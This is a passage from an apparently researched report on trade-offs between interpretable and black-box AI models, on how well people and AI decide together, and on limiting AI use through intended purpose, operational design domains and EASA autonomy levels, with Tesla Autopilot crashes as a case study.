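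London replies that the model in this example is correct about patients' risk under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who can safely go without that care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, agrees that the model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict outcomes under the usual treatment, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

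How a hospital would discover the problem remains in dispute. London proposes considering which questions the data can support, then running a trial. The project's researchers knew the data well, yet they seem to have learned of the asthma pattern from a readable rule and missed the others. A trial might have uncovered the mistake, but possibly only after doctors had sent asthma patients home. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) defend using opaque methods in astronomy, provided that other methods independently check the results. The pneumonia data offered no such check on what would happen to asthma patients without intensive care.

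The example supports reading a model before using it, a task for developers and medical experts who have time to study 56 graphs. A separate test with doctors on a busy ward is needed to find out whether they would also catch enough errors to make up for a loss in accuracy.

### When the measurement misses the point

A measured loss of accuracy may also matter less than it seems. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues that people who debate the trade-off often treat two technical measures as if they were the values behind them. Developers count leaves or inputs, but users want to catch errors, contest decisions or know when to trust the system. If a 12-leaf tree doesn't help users do these things better than a black box, an organisation that gives up accuracy for it gains nothing. Fazelpour cites a study in which people trusted predictions less after learning that they came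 from a simple decision tree, although its simplicity was meant to increase trust.

Accuracy can also be measured against the wrong outcome. Fazelpour describes a health programme that used patients' medical spending as a proxy for their need for care. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model could predict spending accurately and still direct help to the wrong people. The kidney study similarly uses acceptance within 100 offers as a proxy for whether a kidney can be saved.

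This objection undermines both a complexity limit that nobody has tested with users and the claim that a black box with a higher test score will lead to better decisions. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge that prioritising interpretability is a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. If doctors ignore the black box, its extra accuracy does not reach patients, but their preference for an interpretable system does not show that it improves care.

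### How the loss varies with the data

The loss in accuracy tends to be small when people have already produced meaningful inputs for the model, such as a blood pressure reading or a count of past offences. Each of these numbers summarises a great deal of information, and the model only has to combine a few of them. The following results are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different measures and different degrees of simplicity.

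| Data | Interpretable model | Black box | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia patients, 46 inputs (Caruana and colleagues) | AUC 0.857 | AUC 0.849 | None |
| Hospital readmissions, 3,956 inputs (Caruana and colleagues) | AUC 0.783 | AUC 0.784 | Almost none |
| Public datasets with a yes-or-no outcome (Selbæk and Hammer) | AUC 0.900 | AUC 0.917 | 0.017 |
| Donor kidneys (Pollack and colleagues) | 80.2% correct, with deferral | 81.5% correct | 13 errors per 1,000 |
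| Hotel reviews (Lai and colleagues) | 86.3% correct | 90.9% correct | 46 errors per 1,000 |

The readmission model shows why a model's size should be reported with its accuracy. It is as accurate as the black box, but it has more than 4,000 terms, so no user could work out its output from memory. Caruana and colleagues present only the most important terms for each patient.

For images and sound, simple models trained on raw data are far less accurate than neural networks. A single pixel means almost nothing, and a linear model gives each position in a picture a fixed weight, so its output can change completely if a dog moves a little to the left. A neural network learns to recognise edges, then shapes, then ears and paws, wherever they appear. The gap is smaller for text because individual words carry meaning. A linear model can spot fake reviews fairly well by their vocabulary, but it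 does poorly when the meaning depends on word order.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images, but argues that part of the process can still be interpretable. She describes neural networks that identify birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the black boxes researchers had built them from. As with the hybrid that Schwartz and colleagues used for birds, people can check what the networks compared but not how they calculated the similarity. A complexity limit that covered every step from pixels to species would still exclude them.

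## Choosing the model that performs best with its user

A simple model that makes more errors than a black box can still lead to better decisions if its users catch enough of those errors. A patient's care depends on the doctor's final decision, so a hospital choosing between the two models should compare the decisions its doctors make with each. It can't assume that a doctor's review will fix either model's mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that putting a person in the loop does not by itself ensure good judgement.

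### A break-even calculation

Three numbers determine how many wrong decisions remain after users have gone through a model's outputs:

final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Here e is the model's error rate, d is the share of its errors that users correct, and f is the share of its correct outputs that users replace with wrong ones. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Complex model | Simple model |
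|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate (e) | 8% | 10% |
| Errors that users catch (d) | 10% | 40% |
| Correct outputs that users spoil (f) | 1% | 1% |
| Errors that get through | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| Errors that users add | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Final error | 8.1% | 6.9% |

On its own, the simple model makes 20 more errors per 1,000 cases than the complex model, but 12 fewer remain after users correct the errors they catch. The two models' final error rates are equal when 0.10(1 − d) + 0.009 = 0.0812, where d is the share of the simple model's errors that users catch. This gives d = 0.278, so the simple model has the lower final error rate once users catch more than about 28 percent of its errors. If it made errors in 15 percent of cases, they would have to catch about 52 percent of them.

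If d and f were the same for both models, and close to these levels, the more accurate model would perform better. The case for the simple model therefore depends on users handling its outputs better. An organisation has to measure whether they do, because in the experiments on apartment prices, seeing a model's workings did not reliably help people catch its errors.

Small changes in f matter too, because correct outputs far outnumber errors. If users of the simple model spoiled 2.4 percent of its correct outputs instead of 1 percent, its advantage would disappear. People who can understand a model may well overrule it more often, sometimes wrongly.

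An average can also hide what happens when the model is badly wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes an experiment where people judged whether patients were heading for an emergency. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the algorithm was most wrong, their performance worsened by more than 100 percent, even though the data shown with the prediction did not support the prediction. A hospital should therefore separately assess people's decisions when the model is right, slightly wrong and very wrong.

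Users catch few errors in cases that they find hard. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about hazards, which get through only if the person and the AI both miss them. Suppose each misses 20 percent. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 4 percent of the hazards, but if they miss the same ones, both will miss 20 percent. A weaker model that fails on different cases could therefore be a better partner than a stronger one that fails where people do. The arithmetic assumes that people act on every correct warning, and it leaves out the drawbacks of false ones.

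### Errors that users can learn

Users are more likely to catch errors if they know where to expect them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used an online game to study how people learn a model's error boundary. Objects passed along an assembly line, and an AI recommended whether to label each one defective. A player who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The player could also press a "compute" button, which gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

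The researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so players couldn't learn to predict them. Players could make money only by working out when Marvin failed. Each version of the game had 25 players, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. This may also have excluded some who tried but couldn't find the pattern.

Scores were higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They also tended to fall as the objects gained more visible features, because players had more possible patterns to consider. But for a given number of visible features, scores rose when the combination Marvin failed on had more conditions, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

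Players chose the best action much more often when Marvin's mistakes were consistent. In some versions, Marvin made mistakes only on objects with the critical combination, getting all, 85 percent or 70 percent of them wrong. The share of players who chose the best action in these versions rose with practice towards 100 percent. In another version, Marvin got 85 percent of those objects wrong and also 15 percent of all the others, and the share stayed close to 50 percent.

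The payoffs may explain part of this. When Marvin was always right outside the critical combination, accepting its advice there earned 4 cents per object. When Marvin was wrong 15 percent of the time there, accepting its advice earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). Players therefore had less to gain from learning the pattern, which was also harder to learn.

One player took many rounds to learn even a simple pattern, which was that Marvin failed on small circles. The player first learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones before working out that the colour didn't matter. In a hospital, learning this way would mean making wrong decisions about patients.

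A simple model does not necessarily have a simple error boundary. A neural network might read X-rays well except when the patient has a metal implant, an exception a radiologist can easily remember. A model with three rules might make scattered errors because it ignores most of what matters. Bansal and colleagues warn that simplifying a model can make its errors less consistent, since a simpler model may misclassify some of the cases near its dividing line. Errors that depend on inputs users can't see also look random to them. That is a reason to limit a model to visible inputs, even if the number of inputs stays the same.

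Developers can also keep the model and tell users where it fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of how an AI performed on particular types of cases, including its likely failures. The descriptions improved the joint results of the people and the AI in three experiments. For this to work, the developer must find the weak spots and state them plainly, which Ford did not do in its manual for detecting stationary cars when driving above 65 mph.

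There is still little evidence about which error patterns people cope with best, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper for the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, notes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether people are especially put off by errors on easy tasks, with 577 participants and an AI that made errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of its diagrams. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not deter them significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment does not show whether a pattern that is easier to learn would have changed their behaviour.

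### When to accept an output

Checking takes effort, so users also need to decide which outputs to check. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) describes a user who sees the AI's recommendation and its confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the case alone. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *B* points. Solving a case alone takes effort worth *L* points, and the user gets a fraction *a* of those cases right.

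If the AI's confidence p is also its true chance of being right, the average values of the two options are:

accept: p − (1 − p)B

solve: a − (1 − a)B − L

The user should accept when the first value is at least as high as the second. Adding B to both gives (1 + B)p ≥ (1 + B)a − L, and dividing by 1 + B gives the rule:

accept if p ≥ a − L ÷ (1 + B)

For a user who is always right when working alone (a = 1), with L = 0.5 and B = 1, the threshold is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A user who is right 80 percent of the time should accept anything at or above 0.55. If a wrong decision loses 5 points instead of 1, the threshold for the user who is always right rises to 0.92.

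Under this rule, the model's accuracy matters only in the cases where the user accepts its advice, so improving it from 50 to 70 percent in the other cases changes nothing. The next example, also invented, compares two models over 100 cases, with a threshold of 0.75.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the user accepts | 40, at 95% confidence | 70, at 90% confidence |
| Cases the user solves | 60, at 70% confidence | 30, at 50% confidence |
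| Model's accuracy on its own | 80% | 78% |
| Wrong final decisions | 2 | 7 |
| Average points per case | 0.66 | 0.71 |

An accepted output from model A is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 points on average, and a case the user solves is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. Model A therefore averages 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.66 with its user. Model B averages 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.71, so it scores higher with its user even though it is less accurate.

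However, model B leads to more wrong decisions. It scores higher because it saves the user from solving 30 cases, which under these assumptions outweighs five extra errors. If solving a case subtracted only 0.2 points, model A would score higher, by 0.84 to 0.80. It would also score higher if each error subtracted 5 points, by 0.58 to 0.50, because the user would no longer accept any of model B's outputs. An organisation has to decide how much weight to give staff time and errors before it can tell which model performs better with its users.

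### Training a model for its team

Bansal and colleagues then trained models to maximise the team's points instead of each model's own accuracy. They used four real datasets (two on different kinds of credit risk, one on re-arrest and one on deaths in hospital) and two artificial ones. For each dataset they trained a linear model and a small neural network, with a = 1, L = 0.5 and B = 1.

They measured both expected utility and utility from actual outcomes. Expected utility depends on the model's confidence in the correct answer, so an accepted correct output is worth 0.6 points at 80 percent confidence and 0.98 points at 99 percent. Both outputs earn a full point when utility is counted from actual outcomes. A model can therefore raise its expected utility by becoming more confident in answers that were already right, without improving any decisions.

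Expected utility mostly rose, with the largest gain on Scenario1, an artificial dataset designed to illustrate the idea. There, the linear model's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points, while the team's expected utility rose by 0.102 from 0.524 and its utility from actual outcomes rose by 0.061. But utility from actual outcomes fell on all four real datasets, by 0.019 to 0.075 for the linear models and by 0.021 to 0.074 for the neural networks.

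The FICO credit data show that the measures can conflict. The most accurate linear model was right 73 percent of the time, but the team's expected utility was 0.487, compared with 0.5 for a person working alone. Training the model for the team raised expected utility to 0.5 by making the model uncertain about everything, so the person did all the work. But the team's utility with the original model was 0.575 when calculated from actual outcomes, so the training had removed an AI that was helping.

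To check whether a poor training method caused the two measures to disagree, Bansal and colleagues searched exhaustively through linear models with two inputs. The measures still disagreed. When they searched directly for the best actual outcomes, they found models that performed better with a user than the most accurate model did on two of the four real datasets, but the gains were only 0.005 and 0.007.

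The study had no human participants. Its simulated user applies the acceptance rule perfectly and believes the model's stated confidence. Bansal and colleagues say such trust could be dangerous in practice because a confident model can fail when conditions change. Their work proves that the most accurate model does not always perform best with its user, but it gives little reason to expect that giving up accuracy in this way would produce large gains on real data.

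### Learning an AI partner's weaknesses

Real people can get better results when they know a system's weaknesses. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports a study with experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft 2. In a small custom version of the game, two groups of five marines defended a base against waves of three enemies. The player could control both groups or let an AI control one.

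The researchers deliberately made the AI fail in about a third of the waves. For example, one version walked towards the enemies without shooting if there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with it again after studying replays with explanations of its actions. The explanations improved their understanding of the AI and their scores, and the researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

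Players learned when to use the AI, and many also learned to prevent its failures, for instance by luring enemies out of the bottom left quarter. In the break-even formula, they raised d and also reduced e. A test that only lets users accept or reject outputs would not measure the reduction in e.

False beliefs about the AI were hard to correct. After a few failures, some players called it terrible and were reluctant to use it again. Others understood an explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. The researchers made more progress by showing striking examples of good and bad play side by side and having players read the explanations aloud.

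Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner than a complex one. They did not test this, since their study compared play before and after explanations and included no simpler AI. Their first StarCraft scenario offers some support, because it needed an AI too sophisticated to explain to players in the hour available.

The researchers' earlier AI for the Atari game Amidar seemed to dodge enemies cleverly but had only memorised good moves for familiar situations. Its score fell sharply when they removed enemies or moved the player to another part of the board. A user who had watched only ordinary play would not have known where it would fail. However, the main study is also evidence for keeping a capable AI and teaching people its weaknesses.

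### People and AI compared with either alone

Choosing between two models for a team of a person and an AI makes sense only if the team is worth having. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well AI performed alone, and how well the two performed together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

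| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. There was a loss on decision tasks (−0.27) and a gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or picture (+0.19), though the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

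Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate the pattern. In each, the AI was right 73 percent of the time. People classifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Errors fell from the AI's 27 percent to the team's 10 percent, so people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors (17 ÷ 27). People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which is less than the AI's own 73 percent, so they must have spoiled more correct outputs than they fixed wrong ones. For example, if they corrected 9 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 reviews, they must have spoiled 13 correct outputs.

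Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a more accurate model is more likely to outperform its users, and their corrections are then more likely to make things worse. When the model alone does better than the team, the organisation should at least consider letting it decide. It may still need a person for legal or ethical reasons, in which case it should check whether people decide better with the AI than without it. The same pattern appears when people compare photographs of faces. In the earlier studies reviewed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people with AI support never did better than the AI alone.

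*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) describes two possible causes of a disappointing result. The model may be so much more accurate than its users, or make errors so similar to theirs, that even perfect use of its advice would not beat the model alone. Or a better result may be possible, but users can't achieve it. To find out which, a tester can have users and the model judge the same cases separately, then combine their answers with a statistical formula. If the combined answers are more accurate than both the users alone and the model alone, but users working with the AI are not, better training, a better display or a model with more predictable errors might help. If even the combined answers are not more accurate, a different model or full automation is more promising.

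The experiments in the meta-analysis also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the meta-analysis's 74 papers. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

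When people got both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (+0.30), though the uncertainty was large. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). This fits the assembly-line game, in which players needed many rounds of wins and losses to learn when Marvin failed. But this compares different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally, so something else could explain the difference.

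Users may get little feedback at work. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the model was right, while a radiologist may learn of a missed tumour a year later or never. A trial that gives instant feedback could therefore overestimate how well radiologists will learn when a model errs.

### Advice that agrees and advice that corrects

People may stop listening to a model even if it is right where they are wrong. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, distinguish a complementary model, trained mainly on cases where people feel unsure, from an aligned model, trained to agree with people where they feel confident. They assume that people ignore the AI when confident and, when unsure, follow it with probability r, the share of confident cases in which the AI agrees with them.

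Suppose that when the user is unsure, the AI is right 80 percent of the time and the user 40 percent. Suppose also that the user follows the AI's advice in these cases as often as it agrees with them when they are confident. If the AI agrees in 90 percent of the confident cases, the team will be right in 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 percent of the unsure ones. If it agrees in only 60 percent, the team will be right in 64 percent, because the user follows its advice less often even though the advice is just as accurate.

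Amin and colleagues tested this with pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. They simulated the human-AI team's decisions from people's earlier answers and confidence, so nobody used the models live. Without a model, the simulated person was right 65.1 percent of the time.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the simulated user |
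|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Aligned and complementary models, with automatic switching | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The complementary model was almost 9 percentage points less accurate than the standard one, yet the team did slightly better with it. The researchers had stopped training the models early so that they would be about as accurate as people. This left people more room to contribute than they would have with the best available image classifier.

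The largest gain came from a system that shows, for each picture, the advice of whichever of two models is more confident. Switching makes the AI more complex, so this result counts against the idea that a better partner has to be simpler. But the system was right 82.6 percent of the time on its own and 75.1 percent with the user, so if only accuracy mattered, it should have made the decisions itself. The simulation also assumes that users' trust depends on agreement, and it doesn't test whether real users could learn the errors of a system that switches between two models.

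### Running the comparison

An organisation choosing between two models can test users alone, each model alone, and users with each model, all on the same kinds of cases. As in the tests for a complexity limit, each model needs its own group of users, who should have practised with it long enough to learn its usual errors. The tester records the final decision and the time taken for each case.

A trial that counts only final errors must be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 8.1 and 6.9 percent in the first example, the tester would need about 7,300 decisions with each model, and more if each user makes many of them. Estimating d and f separately is quicker. About 30 planted errors per model could be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 10 percent from one of 40 percent, if each error goes to a different user. With about 1,500 correct outputs, the tester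 could estimate an f of 1 percent to within half a percentage point. The tester can then put these estimates into the formula along with each model's ordinary error rate.

If the planted errors make people more alert than usual, d will be too high for both models. This could change which model the organisation chooses, because extra alertness may help more with one model's errors than with the other's. After choosing, the organisation can check the estimate against the errors that are found in use.

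### When a better model replaces a familiar one

The comparison also has to be repeated when the developer updates the model, because d depends partly on what users have learned about the old one. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98 percent but introduces errors for elderly patients.

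Suppose the old model made 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the doctor caught 40, leaving 10. If the new model makes 20 errors, all concerning elderly patients, and she catches none, the number of wrong decisions doubles to 20. The update would reduce the errors that get through only if she caught more than half of the new model's errors. She may also continue to overrule the AI in cases it used to get wrong and now gets right.

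Bansal and colleagues tested such updates in the assembly-line game. After 75 of 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. Some players got an update that only removed errors, for example by narrowing them from all blue squares to small blue squares, and their results improved. Others got an update that introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right, and they did worse than players who kept the old, less accurate version. Their performance stabilized again as they learned the new pattern, so an incompatible update might still improve results over years of use. The danger is greatest just after the change, when users feel most familiar with the system and their knowledge is out of date.

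A compatibility score measures how far an update preserves the old model's correct outputs:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

If the old version got 800 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 850 right, including 740 of those 800, the score is 740 ÷ 800 = 0.925. The new version is more accurate overall but makes 60 errors that users have not seen before.

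Ordinary retraining can do much worse. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 cases and then on 5,000, using data on re-arrest, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A linear model for hospital deaths had the lowest score, even though its AUC had risen from 0.68 to 0.77. Using a simple type of model therefore does not prevent disruptive updates.

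Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors:

total loss = L + λD

L is now the usual loss over all cases, and D is the same loss counted only over cases the old version got right. With λ = 1, an error on one of those cases counts twice. On the datasets Bansal and colleagues tried, developers could often make an update more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy substantially. An update doesn't have to preserve every correct output to be safe for a particular group of users. If nurses already check everything the AI recommends for infants but accept its recommendations for adults without checking, new errors for infants will do less harm than new errors for adults.

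Updates to a readable model are easier to explain to users. The developer of a scoring system can tell them that an earlier fall now counts for one point instead of two. With a neural network, the developer has to run the old and new versions on the same cases, look for patterns among the new errors, and warn users about them before the update goes live.

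## Restricting the tasks and conditions of use

An organisation may choose a complex model because it performs best with its users, or because no simple model can do the job. The organisation can still limit the tasks and conditions of use so that people only have to supervise the model where they are able to. Five restrictions are common.

| Restriction | Who usually sets it | Usual enforcement | Typical failure |
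|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The developer, then the organisation using the system | Written instructions, contracts | People use the output to answer a different question |
| Operational design domain | The developer, sometimes with a regulator | A manual, a warning, or a lock based on maps and sensors | The system leaves its domain and nobody notices |
| Degree of autonomy | The developer and the regulator; an employer can choose a lower degree | Approval steps and override controls | People approve without checking, or have no time to step in |
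| Bounds on inputs and outputs | Engineers | Automatic checks | A harmful value lies within the bounds |
| Deferral of uncertain cases | The organisation that answers for the errors | Software that passes cases to staff | The model is confident and wrong |

A written instruction works only if people read it, remember it and follow it. A warning appears when people need it, but they stop noticing warnings that rarely matter. A technical lock works without anyone's cooperation, but only if the system can detect the condition that should trigger it.

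### Intended purpose

A system's intended purpose is the task, users and setting for which its developer built it. Under the EU's AI Act, the instructions, technical documents and advertising all help establish this purpose, so a company cannot easily promote a use that its manual excludes. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA (2026)) suggests asking developers which decisions a system may influence and what people should not use it for.

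A good statement of purpose specifies the question that the model's output answers. "Predicts risk in pneumonia patients" restricts use very little, because it covers both planning hospital beds and deciding whom to send home, and the pneumonia models were suited to only the first of these.

Software can't detect why someone wants an answer, so limits on what a system is used for are hard to enforce technically. A hospital can partly restrict a score to bed planning by showing it on the bed-planning screen but not on the discharge screen. The law can also discourage changes of purpose. Under the AI Act, an organisation that repurposes a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's legal duties.

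### Operational design domain

An operational design domain turns a system's purpose into measurable conditions, such as road type, speed or patient age. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) describes an operational domain for the whole product and a more detailed operational design domain for the machine-learning component inside it. For a camera system that guides landings, the operational domain might be daylight approaches to paved runways. The operational design domain would add the angle of the sun, the sharpness of the image and the wear on the runway markings.

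Some conditions depend on others, and EASA expects developers to take this into account. A car might be able to stop for an obstacle from 80 mph on a dry road but only from 50 mph in rain, so separate limits for speed and weather would let it drive too fast in rain. Ford's limits did not tie the car's speed to its ability to react to stationary vehicles.

The developer can keep a system within its domain only where maps or sensors can identify the boundary. A car can look up whether it is on a mapped highway, but it may not detect that roadworks have moved the lanes since the map was made. EASA therefore wants developers to work out what a model will do with inputs from outside its domain, and to plan for conditions in which the system performs badly.

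### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla specified where its Autopilot system should be used but relied on drivers to follow that limit. Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic, while the driver watches the road. In May 2016, a Model S using it hit a truck on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. Tesla had told owners to use Autopilot only on limited-access highways, where no traffic crosses. According to CFJC Today's *Investigators cite Tesla Autopilot limits in fatal crash*, Tesla had built in nothing to prevent its use on other roads.

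Two federal agencies drew different conclusions. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found no defect in Autopilot and no incident in which it had failed to perform as designed, and noted that the system required the driver's continual and full attention. The NTSB, which investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, treated the operational design domain as one of the main safety issues. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, agreed that the system had worked as designed, but said it was "designed to perform limited tasks in a limited range of environments". In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards restricting such systems to the conditions they were designed for. By early 2020 all but Tesla had replied.

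Tesla said publicly in 2017 that it would evaluate the recommendations and keep telling customers that Autopilot was not fully self-driving and that they had to stay attentive (Fortune, 2017). In March 2019, a second Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck, in Delray Beach, Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the impact sheared off the roof and the car coasted about 1,680 feet with its driver fatally injured. Tesla told investigators that operational limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

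This position has some merit, because a driver can see fog or a damaged road that isn't on any map, and a lock would also switch the system off on roads where it might have prevented a crash. But it depends on drivers knowing the system's error boundary. If a car has steered well for months on a road with crossing traffic, its driver has good reason to think the road is suitable, and may discover otherwise only when a truck crosses in front of the car.

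A lock restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have dealt with crossing trucks, but not with drivers who stop watching. In 2018, a Model S hit a parked fire engine on a freeway in Culver City, California. According to E&E News, in *Feds: Tesla's Autopilot design at fault in crash*, the NTSB found that the driver had been distracted by the radio, a bagel and coffee. It blamed his inattention and over-reliance, and a design that let him disengage from driving. The NTSB listed both driver distraction and the operational design domain among the issues in a fatal crash on a freeway in Mountain View the same year. Tesla allowed Autopilot on both roads.

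NHTSA came closer to the NTSB's view after a longer investigation, which it closed in April 2024. It found 467 relevant crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for five seconds or more. Foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on attention were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

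In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the US, though it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from limited-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update did not add the lock that the NTSB had asked for six years earlier, so drivers could still use automatic steering on roads with crossing traffic. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Cars with the update had crashed, and part of the update was opt-in and easy to reverse.

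Fatal crashes have continued. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash in which a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more from federal filings. FSD, Tesla's more capable system, also steers on city streets but still needs a driver's supervision. A crash that happened while a system was engaged wasn't necessarily caused by it, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to judge. The reports also can't show whether the recall reduced the crash rate. That would require knowing how many miles people drove with the system on each type of road before and after the update.

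### Degree of autonomy

A system's degree of autonomy determines what it may do before a person has to agree. EASA grades machine-learning applications by how much authority they leave to the human user, where authority is the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the system does | The user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | A prediction shown to an air traffic controller |
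| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | A suggested radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically while the user can check every decision and override every action | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and reallocates tasks with the user as they work | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the user when safety requires it | Limited, upon an alert | A drone in a fleet, whose flight a supervisor can end |
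| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | A flight nobody supervises |

A system's level depends on the most autonomous function it can perform, even if it rarely uses that function, and a developer in doubt has to assume the higher level. This stops a company from getting a lower level for a virtual co-pilot by pointing out that it mostly displays information.

EASA also considers the consequences of failure, as the nuclear regulators do with their four regions. In aviation, the most critical components have to meet the strictest engineering standards. EASA says that at first it will not accept machine learning in components at the top two of the five assurance levels for aircraft, and will accept models that learn without labelled examples only near the bottom of the scale. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval, so that users don't have to keep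 up with a system that changes in service.

A user may have the authority to override an AI system but fail to notice when to use it. By EASA's definitions, hands-free driving with BlueCruise would probably be Level 2A, because the driver can override anything the car does. The San Antonio driver had that authority but was looking at a screen. Similarly, a pilot who can abandon an automatic landing must notice a problem while there is still enough height to climb away. EASA's 2026 conference paper acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The timed test described earlier could answer that question for each level. If users fail it, the developer should lower the system's autonomy.

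None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA describes the rules as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft of the next concept paper in June, which adds Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter than EASA about opaque models. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes its view that black-box systems are unsuitable for such applications. EASA would accept some of them with additional safeguards.

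### Bounds on inputs and outputs

Engineers can confine a model by fixing which inputs it receives and which outputs it can send. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) gives the example of a machine-learning controller that keeps the liquid in a chemical tank at the right level, a task for which engineers could not use a conventional controller. If such a controller has few inputs and one output, engineers can test it for exactly that use. A separate safety system can then handle the consequences if it fails.

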